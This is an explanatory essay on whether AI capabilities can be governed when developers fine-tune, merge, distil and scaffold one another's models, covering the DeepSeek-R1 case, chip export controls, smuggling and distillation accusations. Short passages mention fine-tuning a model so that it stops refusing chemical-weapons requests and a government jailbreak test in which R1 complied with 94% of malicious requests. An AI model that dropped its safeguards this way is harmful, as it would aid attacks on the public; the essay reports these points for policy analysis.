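# Whether AI capabilities can be governed when many labs build on one another's models

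## How AI developers build on one another's models

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a file of billions of numbers called weights, plus a little software that runs them. During training, a computer works through enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights in small steps until the model predicts the text well. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model and change it.

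AI developers seldom start from nothing. Companies, universities and hobbyists in many countries make new systems from weights, model outputs, data, methods or tools that others produced. Recombination is a general name for this practice.

Building on one another's models creates a problem for governments, because rules for advanced AI usually target a single company that trained the model, knows roughly what it can do, and has an office inspectors can visit. Suppose a firm in Hangzhou trained a model, a firm in Tokyo trained it further on medical text, and a programmer in Lagos wrote the software that lets it browse the web and run code. None of the three made the whole system, and each government has jurisdiction over at most one of them.

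*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses the term downstream developer for anyone who modifies a model that another developer made. In the paper's example, the original developer has trained a model to refuse requests for advice on acquiring chemical weapons. A downstream developer may be able to train the model to stop refusing, and the rule that applied to the original developer would then have achieved little. The original developer also cannot foresee every modification, and the downstream developer may know too little about the original model to judge the result.

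### Who the developers are

The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable models closed. Customers send questions to the developer's servers and get answers back, so the developer can monitor their use and cut them off. These companies have mostly set the frontier, the level of the most capable models at a given time.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Its training data and code often stay private, so purists don't call it "open source". Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and the phone maker Xiaomi. Mistral, in Paris, is the best-known European developer of open weights, and Meta's Llama family was long the best known in the United States. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) attributes the Chinese preference for openness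 partly to American export controls. Chinese firms were short of the best chips and had to build cheaply, and publishing the weights brought them outside developers who improve the technology for free.

Downstream developers range from large corporations to individuals with one graphics card. The best public evidence on whose models they use is the download log of Hugging Face, the website where most developers share weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the site's internal log for June 2020 to August 2025, which covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. It counts one download per user per day. Most of its rankings also exclude downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software repeatedly downloads some old models that nobody is using. By that count, Chinese models accounted for 17.1% of downloads in the year to August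 2025, passing American models (15.8%) for the first time.

Other counts put China much further ahead. Hugging Face's spring report on open source (2026) attributes 41% of the past year's downloads to Chinese models. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reproduces a table that gives China 44.2% for 2025. The table is credited to the same project as the Longpre paper.

| Origin of the model | Share of downloads, August 2024 to August 2025 (%) | Share of downloads, 2025 (%) |
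|---|---|---|
| China | 17.1 | 44.2 |
| United States | 15.8 | 27.9 |
| Users without affiliation | 33.8 | 13.9 |
| International or online groups | 23.8 | 7.2 |
| United Kingdom | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| France | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Germany | 0.4 | 2.4 |

The two columns cannot rest on the same data. The right-hand column has 2.7 billion downloads for China alone in one year, more than Longpre and colleagues count for the whole world in five. As their paper describes, anyone counting downloads must also decide whether to credit a repackaged Qwen model to the repackager or to Alibaba. The left-hand column evidently credits the repackager, because that year's top developer, with 16.4%, is lmstudio-community, a group that converts other people's models into handier formats. Unaffiliated users have a much smaller share in the right-hand column, which suggests that it credits the original maker. If so, the right-hand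 column is the better guide to who made the underlying weights, and the left-hand column to who distributed them last.

Neither column measures use. A company may download a model once and serve a million people with it, and closed models never appear in the log. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate that closed models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. The downloads reflect the market for models that developers can build on, which is the market that matters for recombination.

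### Taking the weights and training them further

Downloading a model is the simplest way to acquire another developer's capabilities, and it spares the recipient the expense of training. Many laws decide which models to regulate using a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (counted in FLOP) that go into training a model, but the downloader uses none. The recipient needs only a machine big enough to run the model. A laptop is enough for a small model, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2.8 terabytes even at one byte per weight, so running it requires a data centre. Most downloads are of much smaller models. The median model that Hugging Face users downloaded in 2025 had 406 million weights, although a few very large models raised the mean to about 20 billion.

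Some groups repackage models by quantising them, which means storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Three such groups accounted for over 22% of recent downloads in Longpre and colleagues' data.

A download leaves only an entry in the host's log. Some developers ask for more, such as Meta, which has users accept conditions or give contact details before they can download Llama. After that, the developer can't see what users do with the model. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor quoted by GZERO Media, points out that users can alter the model privately and keep using an old version even after its developer has found a serious vulnerability in it. The developer of a closed model would replace the vulnerable version on its own servers.

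Most downstream developers then fine-tune, that is, they train the existing model further on new data. The mechanics are the same as in the original training, on a much smaller scale. The developer collects examples of the behaviour he wants, perhaps a few thousand questions with good answers. Software works out, for each weight, which direction of change would make the good answer more likely, moves the weight slightly that way, and repeats. A cheaper variant freezes the original weights and trains only a small add-on, called an adapter. Fine-tuning calls for the weights, the examples, some skill, and a small fraction of the compute that made the original. (Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning as a service. In that case the customer never holds the weights, and the developer can inspect the examples.)

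A derivative model inherits weights from an earlier model, and the record of which models went into it is its lineage. Fine-tuning does not change a model's layout, so anyone with access to the new weights has fairly good evidence of its lineage. The configuration file that software uses to load the model lists the number and size of its layers, which can reveal the earlier model. In March 2026, Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 as the largest Japanese model, with money from the government's national AI programme. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that people who examined its configuration files found it was built on DeepSeek V3. Abeja, a Japanese laboratory in the same programme, used Alibaba's Qwen as its base, as did the makers of Sea-Lion, Singapore's flagship model.

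Developers commonly build on one another's models. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025* reports that 63% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in September 2025 had a Chinese base. But outsiders can check a model's configuration file for signs of its base only when the developer publishes the weights. They would have had no such file to read if Rakuten had offered its model only through a website.

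### Merging

Fine-tuned variants of one base can also be combined directly, by arithmetic on their weights. Merging, as the technique is called, needs little or no further training. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the usual recipe. Subtract the base's weights from the variant's, and what remains is a list of the changes that fine-tuning made. Multiply the list by a scale, add it back to the base, and do the same for every variant. With a separate scale for each variant, as in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), the formula is:

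new weights = base + sum of scale × (variant − base)

Take a single weight whose value in the base is 0.50. Fine-tuning on mathematics moved it to 0.56 in one variant, and fine-tuning on code moved it to 0.46 in another. With both scales at 0.5:

0.50 + 0.5 × (0.56 − 0.50) + 0.5 × (0.46 − 0.50) = 0.50 + 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.51

A computer repeats the sum for every weight in the file.

We can tell very little about what the merged model can do from this one weight, 0.51, because any skill depends on large numbers of weights acting together. Mathematics training had raised the weight by 0.06 and code training had lowered it, but the merged weight is only 0.01 above the base. That may be harmless if the weight mattered little to either skill, but changes to many weights that did matter may have cancelled in the same way.

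In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) measure the cancelling at each weight by subtracting the square of the average change from the average of the squared changes. They call the result interference. For the weight above, the average of 0.06² and 0.04² is 0.0026, the square of the average change is 0.01² = 0.0001, and the interference is 0.0025. By this measure, about 96% of what fine-tuning did to the weight disappears in the merge. Interference can also be large without opposite signs, as when one variant changes a weight a lot and the other leaves it alone, yet that change may hold exactly the knowledge that made the variant useful.

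The damage from merging varies widely. Lee and colleagues merged two specialists that Alibaba had built from the same 7-billion-weight Qwen base, one for mathematics and one for code. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, the specialists scored 84.4 and 81.8, and the plain merge scored 22.0. Of the 22 merges they tried across four model families, 7 fell far below their base model and 15 stayed near it or above it. The standard merging methods include no way to predict these failures before developers build and test the merged model. Lee and colleagues propose a warning score, computed from the weights in minutes, that flagged 5 of the 7 bad merges and none of the other 15. They then kept the score unchanged and used it to predict the results of 14 more merges before testing them, getting 12 right. Their repair method, which shrinks the averaged weight changes where interference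 is high, raised the mathematics-and-code merge's GSM8K score to 81.4.

In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) took four open-weight bases, collected twelve public variants of each, merged random subsets of up to twelve, and tested the results on sixteen benchmarks. The simple formula above was the only one of six methods that reliably beat the base and every individual variant, and the gain was generally under 1%. Much the same arithmetic had produced the fall from 84 to 22. The likely explanation is that the models in that merge had moved further from their base. In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues found that their warning score rose as two specialists trained for longer, and that further training at a higher learning rate made each one better in its own field but made their merge destructive. Alibaba's specialists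 had trained heavily, while many of the public variants on Hugging Face probably stay close to their base models.

Researchers do not yet agree on whether "mergeability" is a property of an individual variant or of the pair being merged. *Will it Merge?* (2026) treats it as mostly a trait of the variant, tied to how much task knowledge the base model already had. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) treats it as a property of the pair. In image models, its predictions from 28 measurements of each pair correlate with merging success at 0.45 to 0.70, which leaves at least half of the variation unexplained. For now, a regulator who knew the abilities of every model in a merge would still have to test the merged model.

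Merging models requires only the weights of two or more variants, free software and an ordinary computer. The variants must share an architecture and, in practice, a base model, so nobody can average a Qwen with a Llama. An outsider who has the merged weights can still recognise the model family. Identifying the variants is harder, because merging keeps only the sum of their changes to the base, and an investigator would need the candidate variants for comparison. Merged models made up only 1.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2025, down from 3.8% in 2023. Laboratories also merge models when training commercial ones. Lee and colleagues note that the Canadian company Cohere does this.

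### Distillation, and the case of DeepSeek-R1

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher many questions, discards the bad answers, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights, only customer access to the teacher or a file of answers that somebody else collected. Distillation is therefore the one form of copying that works on closed models through ordinary customer access, which is why it causes so much hostility. In July 2026 the Trump administration accused Moonshot of distilling American models, which Moonshot denied.

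In the best-documented large case, DeepSeek built openly on other companies' models. In January 2025 it published R1, a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. It also released six smaller models, made by training other companies' models on reasoning that R1 had written. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's technical paper, describes the steps.

DeepSeek's researchers put problems to a version of R1 that was still in training, sampled several answers to each, and kept only the correct ones. They also removed answers that mixed languages or rambled. This produced about 600,000 worked solutions. They added about 200,000 samples of writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks, partly reused from an earlier DeepSeek model. Then they fine-tuned four of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models on the 800,000 samples, with no further training.

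The table gives the average share of problems each model solved in a single attempt. AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, MATH-500 is a set of easier competition problems, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
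| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student on Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student on Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student on Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student on Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student on Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Student on Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
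| OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| OpenAI's o1-mini | 63.6 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 53.8 |

DeepSeek made these measurements itself, and it slightly overstates them. It writes that the 7-billion-parameter student outperforms GPT-4o "across the board", but the student trails on GPQA Diamond, 49.1 to 49.9. Still, models small enough to run on a single good workstation outscored GPT-4o in mathematics eight months after OpenAI presented it as its flagship. The choice of base model also mattered. On AIME, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student outscored a Llama student more than twice its size.

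DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could do as well without a teacher. Its researchers trained the 32-billion Qwen base with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. It scored 47.0 on AIME, against 72.6 for the distilled version of the same base, which was also cheaper to produce. However, no distilled model beat the teacher on any of the four tests, and DeepSeek's researchers concluded that going beyond the existing limit may still take stronger base models and larger reinforcement learning. On this evidence, distillation brings existing capabilities to more people at lower cost but does not extend what the best models can do.

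R1's licence expressly permits users to distil the model, according to the model card, which the software company Modular reproduces. The card places the six distilled models under the licences of their respective base models. DeepSeek named each one after both R1 and its base model, as in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B.

If DeepSeek had chosen a less descriptive name, the configuration file would still have pointed to Llama, but nothing in it would have pointed to R1, because a student model inherits no weights from its teacher. Most evidence of distillation is in the server logs of whoever ran the teacher. When the student's developer runs an open-weight teacher on its own machines, there may be no outside log either. Similarity in style and behaviour is weaker evidence, because chatbot text is now all over the web and a model can pick up another model's habits from ordinary training data.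 A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a check for this problem. DeepSeek's researchers repeated the reinforcement-learning experiment on a Qwen model from August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so that the base model could not have seen any such model's reasoning.

R1 and its six student models can no longer compete with newer and far larger open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has forty times as many weights as the largest of the six. At release, it reportedly matched the most advanced American systems and in some cases outperformed them.

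### Scaffolding and published methods

Some recipients leave the model unchanged and build scaffolding, which is software around a model that lets it do more without new training. Scaffolding may give the model a web browser, a memory that lasts between sessions, or a way to run code and read the error messages. It may also split a job among several copies of the model.

The R1 paper contains a simple example of scaffolding. A short program can ask the 7-billion-parameter student model for 64 answers to each AIME problem and take the most common one. This raises the model's score from 55.5 with a single answer to 83.3, higher than R1 scores on a single attempt. The same method raises GPT-4o's score only from 9.3 to 13.4. Scaffolding improves results on tasks a model can already partly do, but it adds little where the model has little ability to start with, and it uses more computing per question.

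A recipient needs programming skill and access to some model, open or closed. The model's weights don't change, so inspecting them reveals nothing. The developer of a closed model can see an unusual pattern of requests, but nobody else sees what a recipient does with a model on their own hardware. A law that classifies models by training compute misses the gain in capability because that compute hasn't changed.

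The last route, learning from published methods, requires no access to another developer's model. The R1 papers describe the reinforcement learning in enough detail to copy. For each problem, the model writes 16 answers, and a simple program marks them by comparing the final result with the known solution or by running the code against tests. Each answer's weight is its mark minus the group's average mark, with the difference divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the right answers get about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely, and limits how far the model can change in one step. The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* adds the training settings, including the learning rate and the 10,400 steps of the main run.

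The failures reported in these papers may help a competitor as much as the successes. DeepSeek's researchers tried grading each step of the model's reasoning separately, as well as a search method borrowed from game-playing programs, and they explain why neither worked at scale. They also report that early attempts on two smaller models gained almost nothing, so a reader knows to start with a larger one. An afternoon of reading can save a competitor weeks or months of repeating failed experiments.

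Fast following means making progress by learning from a leader's models, outputs, publications and proven methods. The lag is the time a follower takes to reach a level that the frontier has already reached. A follower using a published method still needs a base model, either its own or someone else's, as well as its own problems with checkable answers, experienced staff and a lot of compute. Using the method leaves no trace except a citation, if the follower includes one, and two labs may arrive at the same idea independently.

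### What "governing" can mean here

Governing AI capabilities can mean keeping track of which capable models exist, what went into them, and who is running them. It can also mean pacing, which in these debates is deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. A government could do either without the other. A perfect public register of which models were built from which would not slow anyone down, while a shortage of chips slows developers without revealing what they copy.

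How well each of the two aims can be met also depends on the route. A developer who needs a large training run to apply a published method depends on chips, which governments can restrict, but the finished model carries no mark of where the method came from. Chip controls can't stop someone from merging two model files on a desktop computer, though the merged weights still resemble those of the base model.

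The next sections describe four views of what to do. The first is that the United States and its allies can keep their advantage by controlling access to advanced chips and the best closed models. The second is that capabilities will spread whatever governments do, so rules should deal with harmful uses and effort should go into defences. The third is that a leading country can give up part of its lead by slowing its own developers without waiting for anyone else. The fourth is that a slowdown will hold only if states agree on it, especially the United States and China.

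## The view that control of chips and model access is enough

No regulator can visit every lab that downloads a model, but the labs near the frontier all need the same few kinds of chip, and some also learn from the same few closed models. If the United States and its allies control who gets the chips and access to those models, they may be able to govern labs over which they have no legal power. The best-known advocate of this approach is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes the case at greatest length, and Amodei added to it in July in a statement on open-weight models on the company's website. He doesn't claim that these controls would be enough by themselves, since he also wants compulsory safety tests.

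### From scarce chips to a lasting lead

The argument starts from scaling laws, the finding that a model's performance improves predictably as its developer uses more compute and data. A lab with few chips therefore trains weaker models. It also runs fewer of the experiments labs use to discover better training methods, so Anthropic expects a chip shortage to slow the lab's progress on methods too.

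Only a few companies can make the chips. Nvidia and AMD design them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, Samsung and Micron supply memory, and the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print the circuits. China has no access to ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and it can't yet make the fastest kind of memory at scale. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027.

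*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, had already made a more general case for governing compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI, at almost no cost, whereas chips are physical objects that a government can count and stop people from getting. A government can also find a large data centre, because it fills a building and uses a great deal of electricity. The paper warned, however, that careless rules on compute could damage privacy and concentrate power.

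Export controls turn this scarcity into leverage over foreign labs. The US government cannot order DeepSeek to test a model before releasing it, but it can bar Nvidia from selling DeepSeek chips. Anthropic puts the American lead at several months or more. It forecasts that tighter controls on chips and distillation could extend that lead to between 12 and 24 months, though the company has a stake in the outcome.

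Distillation is the weak point in this view, because it lets a lab build a much better model than its chips would otherwise allow. DeepSeek's small distilled R1 models showed that a modest amount of fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers can greatly improve a smaller one. Amodei accepts that distillation can bring Chinese labs within a few months of the American frontier, and wants the government to deter it for that reason, though he denies that it can close the gap completely. Anthropic adds that chip controls would help here too, since large-scale distillation also takes compute.

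Anthropic argues that a lead matters partly because of who would use the models and partly because of safety. When a rival is close behind, labs feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments grow reluctant to make them wait. Anthropic also argues that Chinese labs take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tried a well-known jailbreaking method on one version of DeepSeek's R1, the model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

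### Why Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 started an argument in Washington about Chinese open-weight models. Some officials were reportedly considering barring American companies from using them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, led an open letter against restrictions. Google and OpenAI signed after first holding back, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier lab that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

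Amodei replied in the July statement for Anthropic that the company had never asked for a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He objects that a ban would address neither of the two dangers he worries about most.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government, above all China's, will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. This danger is the same whether or not the weights are public. The worst case may be a model that a lab trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services. His second fear is that somebody will use a powerful model for a cyberattack or a biological attack, or that the model itself will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may be riskier here, because the developer can't monitor their use or take them back. But a ban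 would stop only law-abiding American businesses, which are unlikely to be the attackers.

He instead wants the United States to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, crack down on smuggling, and act against industrial-scale distillation. He would also require all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to pass tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, but exempt weaker models from startups and universities.

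Amodei also offers the tests as an answer to the open letter, whose signatories held that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. He doubts this for biology, because an attacker with a capable enough model might turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years to produce and distribute. He wants to settle the question by testing each model.

A month earlier, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had proposed a more detailed scheme, in which outside evaluators test every model above a threshold of training compute and the government can block a release. Such a threshold can miss distilled and merged models, which need very little training. The July wording, "sufficiently capable", avoids that problem, but somebody has to judge which models are capable enough to need testing before anyone has tested them.

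Amodei also says that the testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to agree to it. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because an epidemic would threaten China too. His June essay suggests that chips could help if a coalition of democracies shared them among its members and denied them to outsiders, giving other countries a reason to join and accept its standards. Chip controls might therefore encourage some cooperation, but the US government can't impose the tests on a Chinese lab directly.

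### How the chip controls work

The Commerce Department first restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Its rules give each chip a score called total processing performance, which is the number of operations per second (in trillions) multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is roughly 15,800 (990 × 16). The strictest category starts at 4,800, or at 1,600 for chips that pack their performance into a small area, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). Without the second threshold, a buyer could have assembled the same computing power from many smaller chips.

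The American controls also cover chips made abroad, and a Chinese company can't avoid them by buying through a foreign subsidiary, because a buyer whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China also needs a licence, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023).

In December 2025 President Trump made an exception for the H200, which is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Since January 2026 officials have reviewed applications to sell it to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China can't exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, independent testers must check the chips in the United States, and the government collects a 25% tariff.

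Approvals came much faster than deliveries. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that by May, Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had delivered none. Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026) cites congressional records of approvals for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips between December and May. Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, and about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't let them into the mainland. The quarter's sales can't explain that stockpile, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is only $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price.

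On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, and gave no reason. Its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain barred, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese labs also get American chips without Washington's approval. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) notes reports that the Commerce Department itself ignored smuggling.

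In November, Unemployment Labs, a small research group, found evidence in the models themselves that Chinese developers had used export-controlled chips. Before training starts, software fills a new model with random numbers. A graphics chip divides that job among its cores, so one of Nvidia's older Hopper chips with 132 cores leaves a different pattern from a Blackwell with 148 or 152, and traces of the pattern survive training. The group's *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reports the Blackwell pattern in six models released since April by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, including Kimi K3. The researchers also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*.

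The pattern shows which chips created a model's starting weights. The model was probably trained on the same chips, but that is an inference. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* points out that the pattern can't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. If the inference is right, the controls had serious gaps. That would also support Amodei's premise, because four leading Chinese labs were still using American chips four years after the controls began.

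Many of those chips may have been in rented data centres. Until recently, Chinese companies could not buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them abroad, and data centres multiplied in Malaysia and its neighbours. According to Anthropic's paper, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in Southeast Asia on chips they could not have bought.

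The Commerce Department restricted this practice with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country now needs a licence if the centre gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H200 chips or 334 of its B200s would exceed this limit. Unemployment Labs estimates that Kimi K3's final training run took thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months, so the limit is far below what such a run needs.

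The rule requires chip sellers to find out who their customers' customers are and who owns them. If a data centre won't say, the law presumes the seller knew about the Chinese users. Sellers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American-owned buyers. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Martin Lau, president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

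Still, the rule has a large gap because it doesn't cover chips inside the United States, which have not been exported. It may also be open to challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that the department used to advise that selling computing capacity was outside its export rules, and that it had backed a bill to give it authority over remote access. The department now says that some of these arrangements have been illegal since 2023. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the department's advice that companies in violation should report themselves.

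Congress may go further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are.

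Such a check could be an inspection, a statement from the company, or a signal from the chip itself. To get a signal, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second and the message has to travel both ways, so a chip that answers within 10 thousandths can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. In March 2026 Nvidia's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Nvidia's own staff had privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). At the end of November, Nvidia announced that foreign companies renting out its chips must install software that can report the chips' location, which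 makes the claim of infeasibility hard to maintain.

The bill may prove weak for other reasons. Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March text would let the Commerce Department choose "periodic" inspections instead of the signal. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the chips before they arrive.

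### The distillation accusations

The other half of the approach is controlling access to closed models, and there is less public evidence about it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models through about 24,000 accounts. In July the US government accused Moonshot of distilling American models, which Moonshot denied. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the administration has also considered sanctions against the Chinese labs it suspects of distillation. A House committee unanimously approved a bill against the practice.

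Some researchers doubted the accusations. Outsiders can't easily check them, because the best evidence is in the accuser's own server logs. Even a complete log would show only how much text a lab collected. To know how much that text improved the lab's model, someone would have to train the same model without it. If Moonshot had both Blackwell chips and outputs from American models, the performance of its Kimi K3 model doesn't show which contributed more.

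"Distillation" also covers much ordinary work. Critics cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* call it a legitimate and useful technique, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows it. Anthropic objects to labs that deceive a company to get its outputs. A law would have to distinguish legitimate from deceptive distillation by how the student model's developer obtained the answers, since the training itself is the same.

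### Objections and replies

Critics say chip controls push China to build its own chips. American officials shared this worry when they allowed H200 sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Chinese firms had stepped up work on their own chips after 2022, and Huawei's were becoming good enough for many uses. A shortage of chips can also force engineers to find ways to train models with less compute.

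Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls, and that China's chip industry is still far behind. It adds that more efficient methods help whoever has more chips to apply them to. Beijing's conduct supports part of this reply. It is evidently prepared to create the shortage itself, since it held back H200 chips that Washington was willing to sell, partly to make Chinese companies buy domestic ones.

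The 4% figure for Huawei is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because it compares Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide output, and a single lab needs far less than that. If thousands of Blackwells were enough for Kimi K3, a small share of Nvidia's output could supply several such labs. Anthropic's best answer is that a lab needs chips for experiments and for serving customers as well as for the final training run, and that the requirement keeps growing.

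Another objection is that Anthropic sells closed models and would profit from restrictions on cheap rivals. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused the company of using safety to defend its business. Amodei answers that he opposes the ban that would most directly protect American AI companies. That is a fair point, but a crackdown on distillation would also protect Anthropic's business. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make the argument about chips wrong, and Nvidia has an equally obvious interest on the other side. Anthropic's interest matters more for distillation, because much of the evidence comes from the company.

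Controls on chips and access do least about weights that developers have already released. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so about twenty of them can hold the 2.8 terabytes of Kimi K3. The new limit on rented computing starts at 758 H200s. Fine-tuning a smaller model, merging two variants or writing scaffolding takes even less hardware. Amodei concedes that nobody can withdraw weights after release, so he proposes testing models beforehand. He also expects chip controls to slow the training of later, more dangerous models in countries that American law can't reach, but neither measure would affect someone who downloaded Kimi K3 last summer.

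## The view that spread cannot be stopped, so use and defences should be governed

Anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3 since its release in July 2026 can keep it for good. Moonshot couldn't recall the copies even if Beijing ordered it to. Some researchers and many technology companies conclude that many other people will soon be able to do whatever the best labs can do today, regardless of any one government's rules. They would rather governments acted against harmful uses and protected likely targets, such as hospital computers and power grids.

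### What the researchers argue

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies such as electricity, with people staying in control of it. They use the word nonproliferation, familiar from nuclear weapons, for any policy that tries to limit how many people have powerful AI, including export controls, licences to build models and bans on open weights. They want governments to reject such policies and invest in resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm.

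Supporters of this view think nonproliferation would fail because the methods are public and rich states can already afford the cost of training, which keeps falling. A government that persisted would need ever harsher rules to get the same effect. They also think nonproliferation would make a country less safe. If everybody depends on a few companies' models, one flaw exposes everybody, much as Windows computers around the world were exposed to worms in the 2000s. And if the weights leak, a country that had counted on secrecy has no other defence ready.

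Narayanan and Kapoor's advice depends on their forecast. They concede that nonproliferation would be appealing, and possibly necessary, if AI were about to become a superintelligence that could escape human control. They also admit that some resilience measures, including open releases, would make such a system harder to contain. They therefore recommend those measures cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course. A government could only partly change course on open weights, because blocking new releases wouldn't undo earlier ones.

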